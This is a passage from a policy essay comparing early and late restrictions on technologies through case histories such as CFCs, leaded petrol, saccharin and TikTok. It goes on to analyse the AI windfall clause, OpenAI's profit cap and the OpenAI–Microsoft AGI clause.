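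Triggers can work when the legislature still wants the result. Thirteen US states had passed laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court ever allowed such bans. The Court did so in June 2022, and most of the bans took effect within a few months, even though people had relied on legal abortion for almost 50 years. These states would probably have passed bans anyway, so the triggers may have affected the date more than the outcome.

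The choice of threshold also matters because a company can often influence the number it is based on. Some AI laws use the computing power used to train a model, and a company can train a model just below the limit. The windfall clause uses a company's profits, which the company can book elsewhere. The result of an independent trial is harder to influence, but somebody has to run the trial, and midodrine's regulators got stuck at that step.

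## Case histories of early and late restrictions

Case histories record who opposed a restriction and what people could have used instead, which counts of votes and approvals rarely do. They are easier to compare if one asks the same questions of each: how much people depended on the technology, what substitutes they had, who resisted, how long the rule took, and whether it lasted.

### Early bans that have held

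By the early 1990s, several armies could have built lasers that would blind enemy soldiers for life. Sweden had proposed a ban in 1986, and in October 1995 the parties to a treaty on inhumane weapons adopted one. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted model, but no army relied on such weapons. The US Defense Department resisted the ban at first but accepted it shortly before the vote. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that no military has fielded a blinding laser since, although many could.

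Armies gave up little under the ban because it covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. Soldiers may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope partly explains why the ban has held. They also find the ban's rationale strange, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill the same people they may not blind.

Human cloning had few defenders. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed a ban on cloning people. Nobody made money from human cloning, and infertile couples could already use IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Most scientists supported the bans because cloning was plainly dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

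Bans on human cloning met serious resistance only where they also covered cloned embryos for medical research. The US House of Representatives passed such a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did. The United States therefore has no federal law against cloning people, though some states ban it and the FDA says it could stop an attempt. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person there or anywhere else, so danger and lack of demand may have done as much as the bans to prevent one.

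Early bans can also fail to cover what they were meant to stop. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. A 1990 British law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Cloning does not involve fertilisation, so a judge ruled in November 2001 that the law did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament closed the gap in less than three weeks. It could act that fast because no clinic or patient stood to lose anything.

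### Early rules that governments later judged too broad

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, three years after proposing the rule. Few people had anything to lose, because Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, the British-French Concorde did not carry passengers until 1976, and airlines could go on using ordinary jets.

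The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains why officials banned supersonic speed when their concern was noise. In 1973 they could not say how loud a sonic boom people would tolerate, and they had no good way to monitor or control booms. They wrote then that they did not object to speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

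The ban was still in force half a century later. The FAA began work in 1986 on noise standards for supersonic aircraft near airports, but withdrew its proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. It did not try to lift the overland ban until President Trump ordered it to in June 2025. Its 2026 proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly an eighteenth of Concorde's. The rule was still pending on 25 August, eight days after public comments closed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Members of Congress have also introduced a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

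Coate and Morris's theory does not explain why the ban lasted so long, since hardly any companies had made investments that depended on it. Freitas-Groff offers a better explanation, which is that few people thought about the rule until start-ups wanted to sell new supersonic airliners. The ban may also have delayed the technology that made it unnecessary, because nobody could earn much from a quiet supersonic aircraft that could not legally fly over land. NASA's quiet test aircraft, the X-59, did not fly faster than sound until 5 June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic*).

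It is hard to say how much travellers lost from the ban, because supersonic travel might have stayed rare without it. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, and only two airlines bought it. The FAA puts a figure on only one saving, about \$2.4 million in the cost of handling applications for special permission.

The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops are a more contested example. The EU adopted its first law on releasing modified organisms in 1990, four years before Americans could buy the first modified tomato. Anyone who wants to plant or sell such a crop must first get it assessed and approved. Seed companies and the US government objected to the rules, but many European consumers wanted even stricter ones. From 1998 to 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. European farmers can now grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it grows in Spain.

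The EU has been more permissive about importing genetically modified crops than about growing them. It has approved dozens for food and animal feed, and its livestock farmers rely on imported soybeans, most of which are modified. Crop farmers could easily use conventional seed instead, but livestock farmers had no easy substitute for cheap imported protein. This comparison supports the claim that dependence weakens restrictions, although growing a modified crop also carries environmental risks that importing it does not.

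In 2010, the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The EU's highest court nevertheless ruled in 2018 that the EU's law on genetically modified organisms covers gene editing, including small changes that could also arise in nature. The law exempts the older practice of mutating seeds at random with radiation or chemicals because that practice has a long safety record.

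In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to free many gene-edited plants from most of these requirements. Crops with genes from unrelated species would stay under the old rules. Organic farmers were among the opponents. Some food companies had also built brands on being free of modified ingredients, so the early rule had created businesses with a reason to defend it.

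### Late rules that succeeded as substitutes arrived

When chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, manufacturers were already using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Governments restricted the chemicals roughly in order of how easily people could replace them. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could switch to other gases or pumps. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners by 1996. Asthma inhalers kept an exemption for years after that, because companies had to redesign the inhalers and test them on patients.

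A CFC molecule does the same damage whatever product it came from, so the order in which uses of CFCs were restricted is unusually good evidence that dependence delays restriction. The evidence is imperfect because spray cans were also an obvious first target, since they release the gas at once while a refrigerator may hold it for decades.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. It initially required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Governments agreed on a complete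 phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992, as substitutes became available.

The first, modest limit therefore gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made a strict limit affordable. Having invested in the substitutes, the companies had little reason to want the treaty repealed. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments have had to restrict those too.

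Leaded petrol shows that a restriction can fail even when few people depend on the product. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The companies behind the additive, which included General Motors, argued that nothing else would work as well. In 1926, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, since it had evidence of harm to workers but not to the public. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades industry paid for most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe.

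By 1970, nearly all American drivers used leaded petrol. Carmakers were then preparing to fit catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins them. In 1973, the EPA issued rules that required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel and refiners to cut the lead in the rest. Most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol, so dependence on lead shrank as drivers scrapped older cars. Refiners could replace lead for a cent or two per gallon. In 1985, with more evidence that lead harms children's brains, the EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90%.

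A complete US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. By about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood had already fallen by more than three quarters since the late 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel because their owners have been slow to get an approved substitute that suits every engine.

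### Late rules that failed or came out weaker

In March 1977, the FDA announced that it would ban the artificial sweetener saccharin because a Canadian study had found bladder tumours in rats. The law required the agency to ban any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Diabetics, dieters and makers of diet drinks protested, and in November Congress suspended the ban and ordered a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the suspension.

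The government had met much less resistance when it removed another sweetener, cyclamate, from American food in 1969 and 1970. Cyclamate was at least as popular then as saccharin was in 1977, and the evidence again came largely from rats. But the makers of diet drinks could switch from cyclamate to saccharin, while in 1977 they had no substitute for saccharin because aspartame did not go on sale until 1981.

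The protesters turned out to be right about saccharin. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report a general scientific consensus that it does not affect people the way it affects rats. They add that nobody could have known this in 1977 and that the label was a reasonable response to the evidence. Congress dropped the label in 2000. The case looks like entrenched users defeating a safety rule, but if Congress had let the ban stand, the mistake would have lasted for decades.

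At about the same time, regulators handled another suspected cause of cancer without a ban. Nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, but they also prevent botulism, and nobody had found a single preservative that could replace them. In 1978, the US Department of Agriculture required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals.

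New York's first attempt to limit Uber failed and a later one succeeded, contrary to the usual claim that technologies are easier to restrict early. In 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to hold the growth of large ride-hailing companies to about 1% a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers a 25-minute wait, and the city dropped the plan within weeks. By 2018, the number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and far more people depended on them for transport or work. In August that year, the City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences.

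By then the harm was more visible. Traffic had slowed, taxi licences had lost most of their value, and several drivers had killed themselves. Many drivers, including some who worked for Uber, wanted the cap because newcomers were cutting into their earnings. The cap also took nothing away from existing drivers or customers. The city has kept it, with exceptions for wheelchair-accessible vehicles and, at times, electric ones. The delay did not prevent a cap, but it limited what the cap achieved, because the fleet was frozen at about 40,000 more vehicles than under the 2015 plan.

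The US law on TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, passed easily but then met resistance where few people expected it. About 170 million Americans used the app. In March 2024, TikTok urged them to call Congress, and users flooded its phone lines, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. President Biden signed the law in April. It required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

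TikTok was unavailable for about half a day. President Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended that order several times. In January 2026, ByteDance handed control of the American app to a joint venture owned mostly by non-Chinese investors. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%, along with the advertising and shopping businesses. The law had always allowed a sale, so it did not simply fail, but the transfer came a year late and users kept the app.

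Unlike the United States, India banned TikTok overnight. The ban came in June 2020, two weeks after Chinese soldiers killed 20 Indian soldiers on the disputed border. TikTok's users in India, about 200 million people, moved to Instagram, YouTube and local apps. American users had similar alternatives, so the difference probably had more to do with what each government wanted than with how much users depended on the app.

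### When a disaster comes first

A disaster can overcome resistance to regulation that evidence alone has not. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. Congress passed the bill the next year and added a requirement that companies show a medicine is safe before selling it.

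Even a terrible event may not lead to restrictions on a product that very many people own. After a man shot dead 16 children and a teacher in the Scottish town of Dunblane in 1996, Britain banned almost all private handguns within two years, and owners handed in about 160,000. After a man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook, an American primary school, in 2012, the Senate failed to pass a milder measure, a bill to widen background checks for gun buyers. The harm was similar and Americans owned vastly more guns, but ownership may not fully explain the different outcomes, because the US Constitution also protects gun ownership and the Senate bill received 54 votes when it needed 60.

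### Surveys of many cases

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is the best-known collection of cases on this subject. The editors of the first volume asked contributors when the first credible warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. The first warning about radiation came in 1896. The first about asbestos came in 1898, about a century before the EU banned it.

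The agency says such delays occur because prevention has clear, immediate costs for identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. Its chapter *More or less precaution?* adds that some scientists resist precaution because they want very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. This resistance is likely to be strongest when a technology is new.

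These volumes cannot show whether timing predicts success. In every case in the first volume, regulators had ignored a warning about a real hazard, so there were no early rules to compare with the late ones. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with a review in the second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged cases of regulation against a risk that did not exist. They accepted a case only if regulators had taken action and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk was not real. Only four cases met both conditions: the saccharin label, the reluctance to approve irradiated food, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and a decision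 to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation.

They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which goes further than their evidence. Four in 88 is the share of critics' complaints that passed a demanding test, not the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken. To find the latter, researchers would have to start from a sample of rules. The test also favours regulators, because a rule does not count as a false alarm while the science is unsettled, and a rule against a real but tiny risk never counts, however much it costs. Two of the four cases were not restrictions on a technology.

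The review is more useful on the harm a mistaken rule can do. Consumers lost little from the delay in approving irradiated food, because factories could make food safer through better hygiene. Substitutes therefore limit the damage if an early rule turns out to be wrong, as well as making the rule easier to pass.

Scharre and Lamberth's survey is better suited to testing the effect of timing, because it includes both successes and failures. They list more than 40 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu laws to a 2008 treaty on cluster bombs, and count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states actually did. Weapons that nobody tried to limit are missing. Sorting some of the clearest cases by whether armies already relied on the weapon gives no simple pattern:

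| Did armies already rely on it? | Limit mostly held | Limit failed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Blinding lasers (1995); nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971); weapons of mass destruction in space (1967) | Gas-filled shells (1899); bombing undefended cities from the air (1907) |
| Yes | Firearms in Japan (from 1607); poison gas (1925); anti-personnel mines (1997) | Crossbows (1139); rules for submarine warfare (1930 and 1936); rules on where to lay mines (1980) |

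Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value matters most, since states rarely give up one that wins battles, whether it is new or old. Simple bans tend to last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because armies stretch the exceptions in wartime. Agreement is easier when few countries need to take part. Fear of retaliation does more than legal duty to keep states to their promises.

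Restricting a weapon before armies adopt it is easier in one respect, because no officers yet depend on it or argue for keeping it. But governments are reluctant to give up a weapon whose value they do not know, and they may not grasp how horrible it is until someone uses it. They can also misjudge how it will develop. The 1899 ban covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans address a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, and leave out technical details that may change.

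Japan's restriction of guns is a striking late success. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the 1590s. After decades of civil war, the new government moved the gunsmiths to one city, and from 1609 it paid them all salaries whether or not they made guns. Few guns were in use for the next 250 years, when Japan faced no serious foreign threat and its warrior class preferred swords. When American warships arrived in 1853, the country had no effective defence, and it soon rearmed.

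Countries that feel threatened can abandon modern bans as well. By 2022, 164 countries had joined the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, and its members had destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack.

### Timing and substitutes across the cases

| Restriction | Dependence at the time | Good substitute? | From warning or proposal to binding rule | Outcome |
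|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | None | Yes | 9 years | Still in force |
| Human cloning (Europe) | None | Yes | Under 1 year to signature | Still in force |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Very low | Yes | 3 years | Repeal proposed in 2026 |
| Growing modified crops (EU) | None | Yes | About 2 years | Partial relaxation agreed in 2025 |
| CFCs | High | Yes, gradually | 4 years for US spray cans, 13 for the treaty | Tightened, still in force |
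| Leaded petrol (US) | Low in 1925, high by 1973 | Yes, by the 1970s | Almost 50 years | Tightened, still in force |
| Saccharin (US) | High | No | Never | Congress blocked the ban |
| Ride-hailing in New York | High by 2018 | Partly | 3 years | In force, with exceptions |
| TikTok (US) | High | Partly | 4 years | Unenforced for a year, then a partial sale |

The four early rules generally passed faster than the late ones and met weaker opposition from industry. But early proposals fail too. A committee cleared leaded petrol in 1926, and the Senate never passed a cloning ban.

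Dependence does not reliably block a late rule. New York passed a cap after dependence had grown, and the United States restricted leaded gasoline when almost every driver used it. Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Regulators banned cyclamate but not saccharin, removed CFCs from spray cans long before inhalers, and allowed modified animal feed while keeping out modified seed. In each pair, people kept the product that was harder to replace. The loss to each user seems to matter more than the number of users.

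This also helps explain why most successful late rules changed a product but let people keep doing what they had done before. Drivers still bought petrol, shoppers still bought deodorant and bacon, and New Yorkers still called cars from their phones. The saccharin ban, by contrast, would have left diabetics with no sweetener. If a technology's harm comes from the feature people value, a late rule of this kind may not be possible.

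Early rules that placed little burden on anyone at first can stay in place after the reasons for them have weakened, as the supersonic ban did. Late rules can too; the warning on saccharin lasted 23 years. When regulators act late, the harm continues while they wait for a substitute or a disaster, and the record of successes leaves this out. Between 1926, when the government allowed leaded petrol back on sale, and the sharp cut of 1985, two generations of American children grew up breathing its fumes.

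## The windfall clause and other promises made before the profits

Governments imposed the limits in these case histories, but a company can also limit itself, and may be most willing to do so while the limit costs it almost nothing. The best-developed proposal of this kind for AI is the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI firm promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea at Oxford University in *The Windfall Clause*. They worried that a few firms' shareholders might collect most of the gains if AI came to do most of the world's work. Under the clause, the money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend it to benefit people everywhere.

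### What a signatory would owe

The payment depends on the firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of annual world economic output. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the part of the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect others to improve on them.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share the firm gives away |
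|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a firm that earns \$5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be \$268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm keeps all of the first \$268 billion. It gives away 1% of the next \$2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining \$2,320 billion, so in billions of dollars it owes

$$0.01 \times 2{,}412 + 0.20 \times 2{,}320 = 24.12 + 464 = 488.12.$$

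The payment is just under 10% of the firm's profit, and nearly all of the payment comes from the 20% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues found that no firm in history had reached that bracket. In their figures for 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached even the 1% bracket.

The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. Small early payments would let the distributor set up its procedures while little is at stake, and would make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. At least one AI developer now earns enough to reach this bracket. Alphabet, Google's owner, made a profit of about \$159 billion before tax in 2025, when world output was roughly \$117 trillion. It would have owed 1% of the \$42 billion above the threshold, or about \$420 million. That is less than 0.3% of its profit, most of which came from advertising. OpenAI lost money that year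 and would have owed nothing.

### Why a firm might sign early

A windfall clause costs a firm little while the windfall is unlikely. A firm that would owe \$500 billion after a windfall, and has a 1% chance of one, has an expected cost of \$5 billion. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected cost rises to \$100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking" for getting firms to commit.

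Waiting also brings the payments closer, which makes them more expensive in today's money. If a firm has a chance $p$ of owing \$488 billion every year, starting $T$ years from now, and discounts the future at 10% a year, the promise costs it today, in billions of dollars,

$$p \times \frac{488 \times 11}{1.1^{T}}.$$

For a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of making such payments from 2060, the promise would cost about \$1.1 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues get \$650 million because they discount slightly differently, and they compare it with the \$447 million in cash that the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. A large company could afford the promise at either estimate. But if the firm had a 20% chance of making payments that start in ten years, the promise would cost about \$414 billion, which no board would treat as an ordinary donation.

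The law might also prevent companies from signing a windfall clause once a windfall is likely. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts allow reasonable corporate gifts and use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signed. They compare it to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about \$100 million. The options eventually brought him more than \$5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when granted. By the same reasoning, shareholders would have a much better case against directors who signed when a windfall was already likely.

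O'Keefe and colleagues also think people would negotiate better terms while conditions are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resentful. This applies the veil-of-uncertainty argument to profits, since a firm that doesn't know whether it will win has some reason to want the winner to share. The argument is weaker if firms already have a good idea of their chances. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to be less willing to sign the more likely they are to earn a windfall, so the first signatories could be the firms least likely to pay.

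A signatory would hope to gain goodwill from customers and staff, and to reduce the risk that governments will tax it heavily or seize its assets. It would get these benefits immediately and pay for them later, if at all. But if the promise persuades a legislature that it need not tax AI profits, and the firm later escapes the promise, the public gets neither the donation nor the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not intend the clause to replace taxation, but they also expect a new tax to be much harder to pass after a windfall, when the firm would have enormous resources for lobbying.

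### A model in which a late promise is often easier

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a different conclusion about timing. In their model, firms race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Firms also dislike losing to a rival. Enmity, $e$, is the strength of this dislike, and equals 0.5 if losing is half as bad as a disaster. A leader whose capability exceeds its nearest rival's by $\Delta$ chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller, so a narrow lead makes the race dangerous.

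A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because the winner gives much of the prize to causes that all the firms value to some extent. Let $\tau$ be the share the firms pledge, and let $d$ be how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies the value of the prize by $1 - \tau d$ and enmity by $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau d)$.

Say that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Winning is worth 1 to it, so its expected payoff is 0.4. Now suppose that $d$ is 0.4. The smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe is

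$$\tau = \frac{1 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 0.71.$$

The prize is now worth only 0.71 to the winner, but enmity has fallen to 0.2, so the leader can be completely safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 even though it has promised away most of the prize. The losing firm's payoff rises too, from 0.20 to 0.57.

Bova and colleagues find that a windfall clause is often easier to agree on after firms know who is ahead. Firms that sign before then have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee safety, because the lead might turn out to be tiny, while those that sign later can see the lead and pledge just enough. The researchers still advise against waiting, because bringing every competitor into an agreement takes time and safety research may be urgent.

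They also conclude that early promises are credible, because firms that would be willing to sign late have little reason to leave a clause they signed early. Their own example casts doubt on this. In it, two firms have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by at least 0.5 with probability $(1 - 0.5/2)^2$, or about 56%. A leader that far ahead would be fully safe without any clause, so it would gain nothing by giving money away. In this example, then, the firm about to win will usually want to leave the clause.

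The model also assumes that no clause takes effect until every competitor has signed, and that a firm can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The incentive to sign in the model wouldn't apply to a firm that thought its AI was perfectly safe.

### How a signatory might escape

The larger the windfall, the more a firm can spend on avoiding payment. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagined a firm with \$11 trillion in yearly profits that could save \$10 trillion by defeating a contract that had cost \$10 million to draft. The firm could rationally spend up to a million times the drafting cost on breaking the contract. Leike doubted that courts had ever dealt with an imbalance of even a thousand to one. For comparison, when McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in the 1990s, it allegedly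 spent several million dollars and they spent about £30,000.

Leike's figures are too high for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. In their 2060 economy, a firm with \$11 trillion in profits would owe about \$1.7 trillion. Extra spending on lawyers also brings diminishing returns, especially against a clear contract. But a firm that owed \$1.7 trillion would still have a very strong incentive to look for ambiguities in the contract.

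O'Keefe and colleagues answer the most obvious ways a firm might evade the clause. Moving profits to a subsidiary would gain the firm nothing if the clause counted the profits of the whole group. Paying shareholders first would be illegal, because companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities. If the firm sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. This last reply holds only if the buyer pays full value, and a firm might license an early version cheaply to a friendly company before outsiders could tell what it was worth.

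John Bridge, who studied the clause as a law student, argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that English courts would do little about a breach like this. When a breach costs someone the chance of future income, the court estimates how likely that income was and awards nothing if the chance was only "remote speculation". A judge might find the idea of a company earning 1% of world output absurd until it happened. Courts can also order a firm to keep its promise, but they seldom do if money would be an adequate remedy, and they refuse if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

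A firm on the verge of a windfall can compare the certain cost of keeping its promise with the uncertain cost of breaking it. If the promise is worth \$500 billion and there is a 30% chance that a court will make the firm pay in full, breaking it costs \$150 billion in expectation, plus legal fees. The promise costs little to sign because a windfall is unlikely, but that also makes it hard to enforce before the profits arrive. Once they arrive, the distributor can prove the amount owed from the firm's accounts, so the danger of a breach is greatest just before then.

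Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having the firm promise a unique kind of share, which courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over. He doesn't consider any of his remedies foolproof. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also warns that competition authorities might treat an industry-wide clause as collusion. Bridge thinks this unlikely, but advises signatories not to publicize the clause heavily or urge rivals to join. That advice is awkward because firms would sign partly for the publicity, and the model by Bova and colleagues depends on every rival joining. Bridge shelved the project in 2023.

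Investors may also prefer firms that have not signed. Suppose half of a firm's value comes from the chance of a windfall like the one in the 2060 example. Giving away a tenth of that windfall would lower the firm's value by about 5%, which is a disadvantage but probably not a fatal one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting signatories sell new shares that have first claim on the profits. This would reassure new investors, but a firm that raised enough money this way could leave the distributor with very little. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives, and they are not very confident that firms should adopt it.

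### OpenAI's profit cap

No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI, which helped to fund the report by O'Keefe and colleagues, came closest with a promise it had made a year before the report. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it announced a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of \$10 million could return up to \$1 billion. Anything above that limit would belong to the nonprofit. The new company had about 100 employees and intended to work on new technology rather than commercial products. OpenAI also warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

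OpenAI changed the cap several times before abolishing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that later investors negotiated their own caps, and that in 2021 the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the multiple was in single digits, apparently for new investors. This was stricter than the 2019 cap, as OpenAI had said it would be. But in 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years and is 38 times as high after 20 years, so it would have limited only investors whose stakes grew very fast for a long time.

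By then ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a large consumer business. In a letter published in May 2025, Altman said the company would switch to ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one organisation might dominate advanced AI, but no longer made sense now that there were many strong competitors. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that demand for AI tools had been much greater than expected. Investors were also pressing for the change, and SoftBank could have reduced a promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

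OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares in place of the excess profits. The shares were then worth about \$130 billion, and the foundation also received a warrant that will give it more if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The board's chair announced that the foundation would first spend \$25 billion on curing diseases and on making society more resilient to AI (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Nolan (2025) describes this pledge as part of an attempt to dampen objections to the restructuring.

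The foundation is not necessarily worse off. OpenAI has not published the total that investors could have earned under their caps, but suppose it was \$1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement, leaving out the warrant and any new shares that would dilute its stake.

| Total value the owners receive | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
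|---:|---:|---:|
| \$0.5 trillion | \$0 | \$0.13 trillion |
| \$1 trillion | \$0 | \$0.26 trillion |
| \$2 trillion | \$1 trillion | \$0.52 trillion |
| \$10 trillion | \$9 trillion | \$2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements give the foundation the same amount when the total is about 1.35 times what the caps allow. Below that, the foundation does better with shares, and above it, the foundation would have received more under the cap, and far more at the extreme profits OpenAI had in mind when it adopted the cap. The warrant narrows that gap by an amount OpenAI describes only as significant.

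The cap was easy to remove because few outsiders besides the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could insist on keeping it. The nonprofit stood to receive the excess profits, but its board also governed the company that needed the investors. The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year, and after talking to them and to civic leaders, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit kept control but lost its claim on excess profits. A windfall clause with an independent distributor would have a defender from the start, though the distributor might not be a strong defender before it had received any money.

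OpenAI made another conditional promise in a 2019 deal with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how its terms changed. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies later needed a more precise test. A 2023 agreement reportedly used the ability to generate about \$100 billion in profits, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would decide. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms meant to give both companies more certainty. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead,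 and the companies gave it up before anyone had to decide whether AGI had arrived.

Two promises by one company are a small sample, and the profit cap was much harsher than a windfall clause. The cap took everything above the limit, while the firm in the 2060 example would lose about a tenth of its profit, so its investors would have less reason to fight the clause. Companies have sometimes kept more modest promises. Google announced before going public in 2004 that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year.

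### Newer proposals for sharing the profits

Most proposals that politicians and AI companies made in 2025 and 2026 rely on legislation instead of a private contract. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax", which might take 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models. That September, US Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund to retrain workers and build infrastructure. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI.

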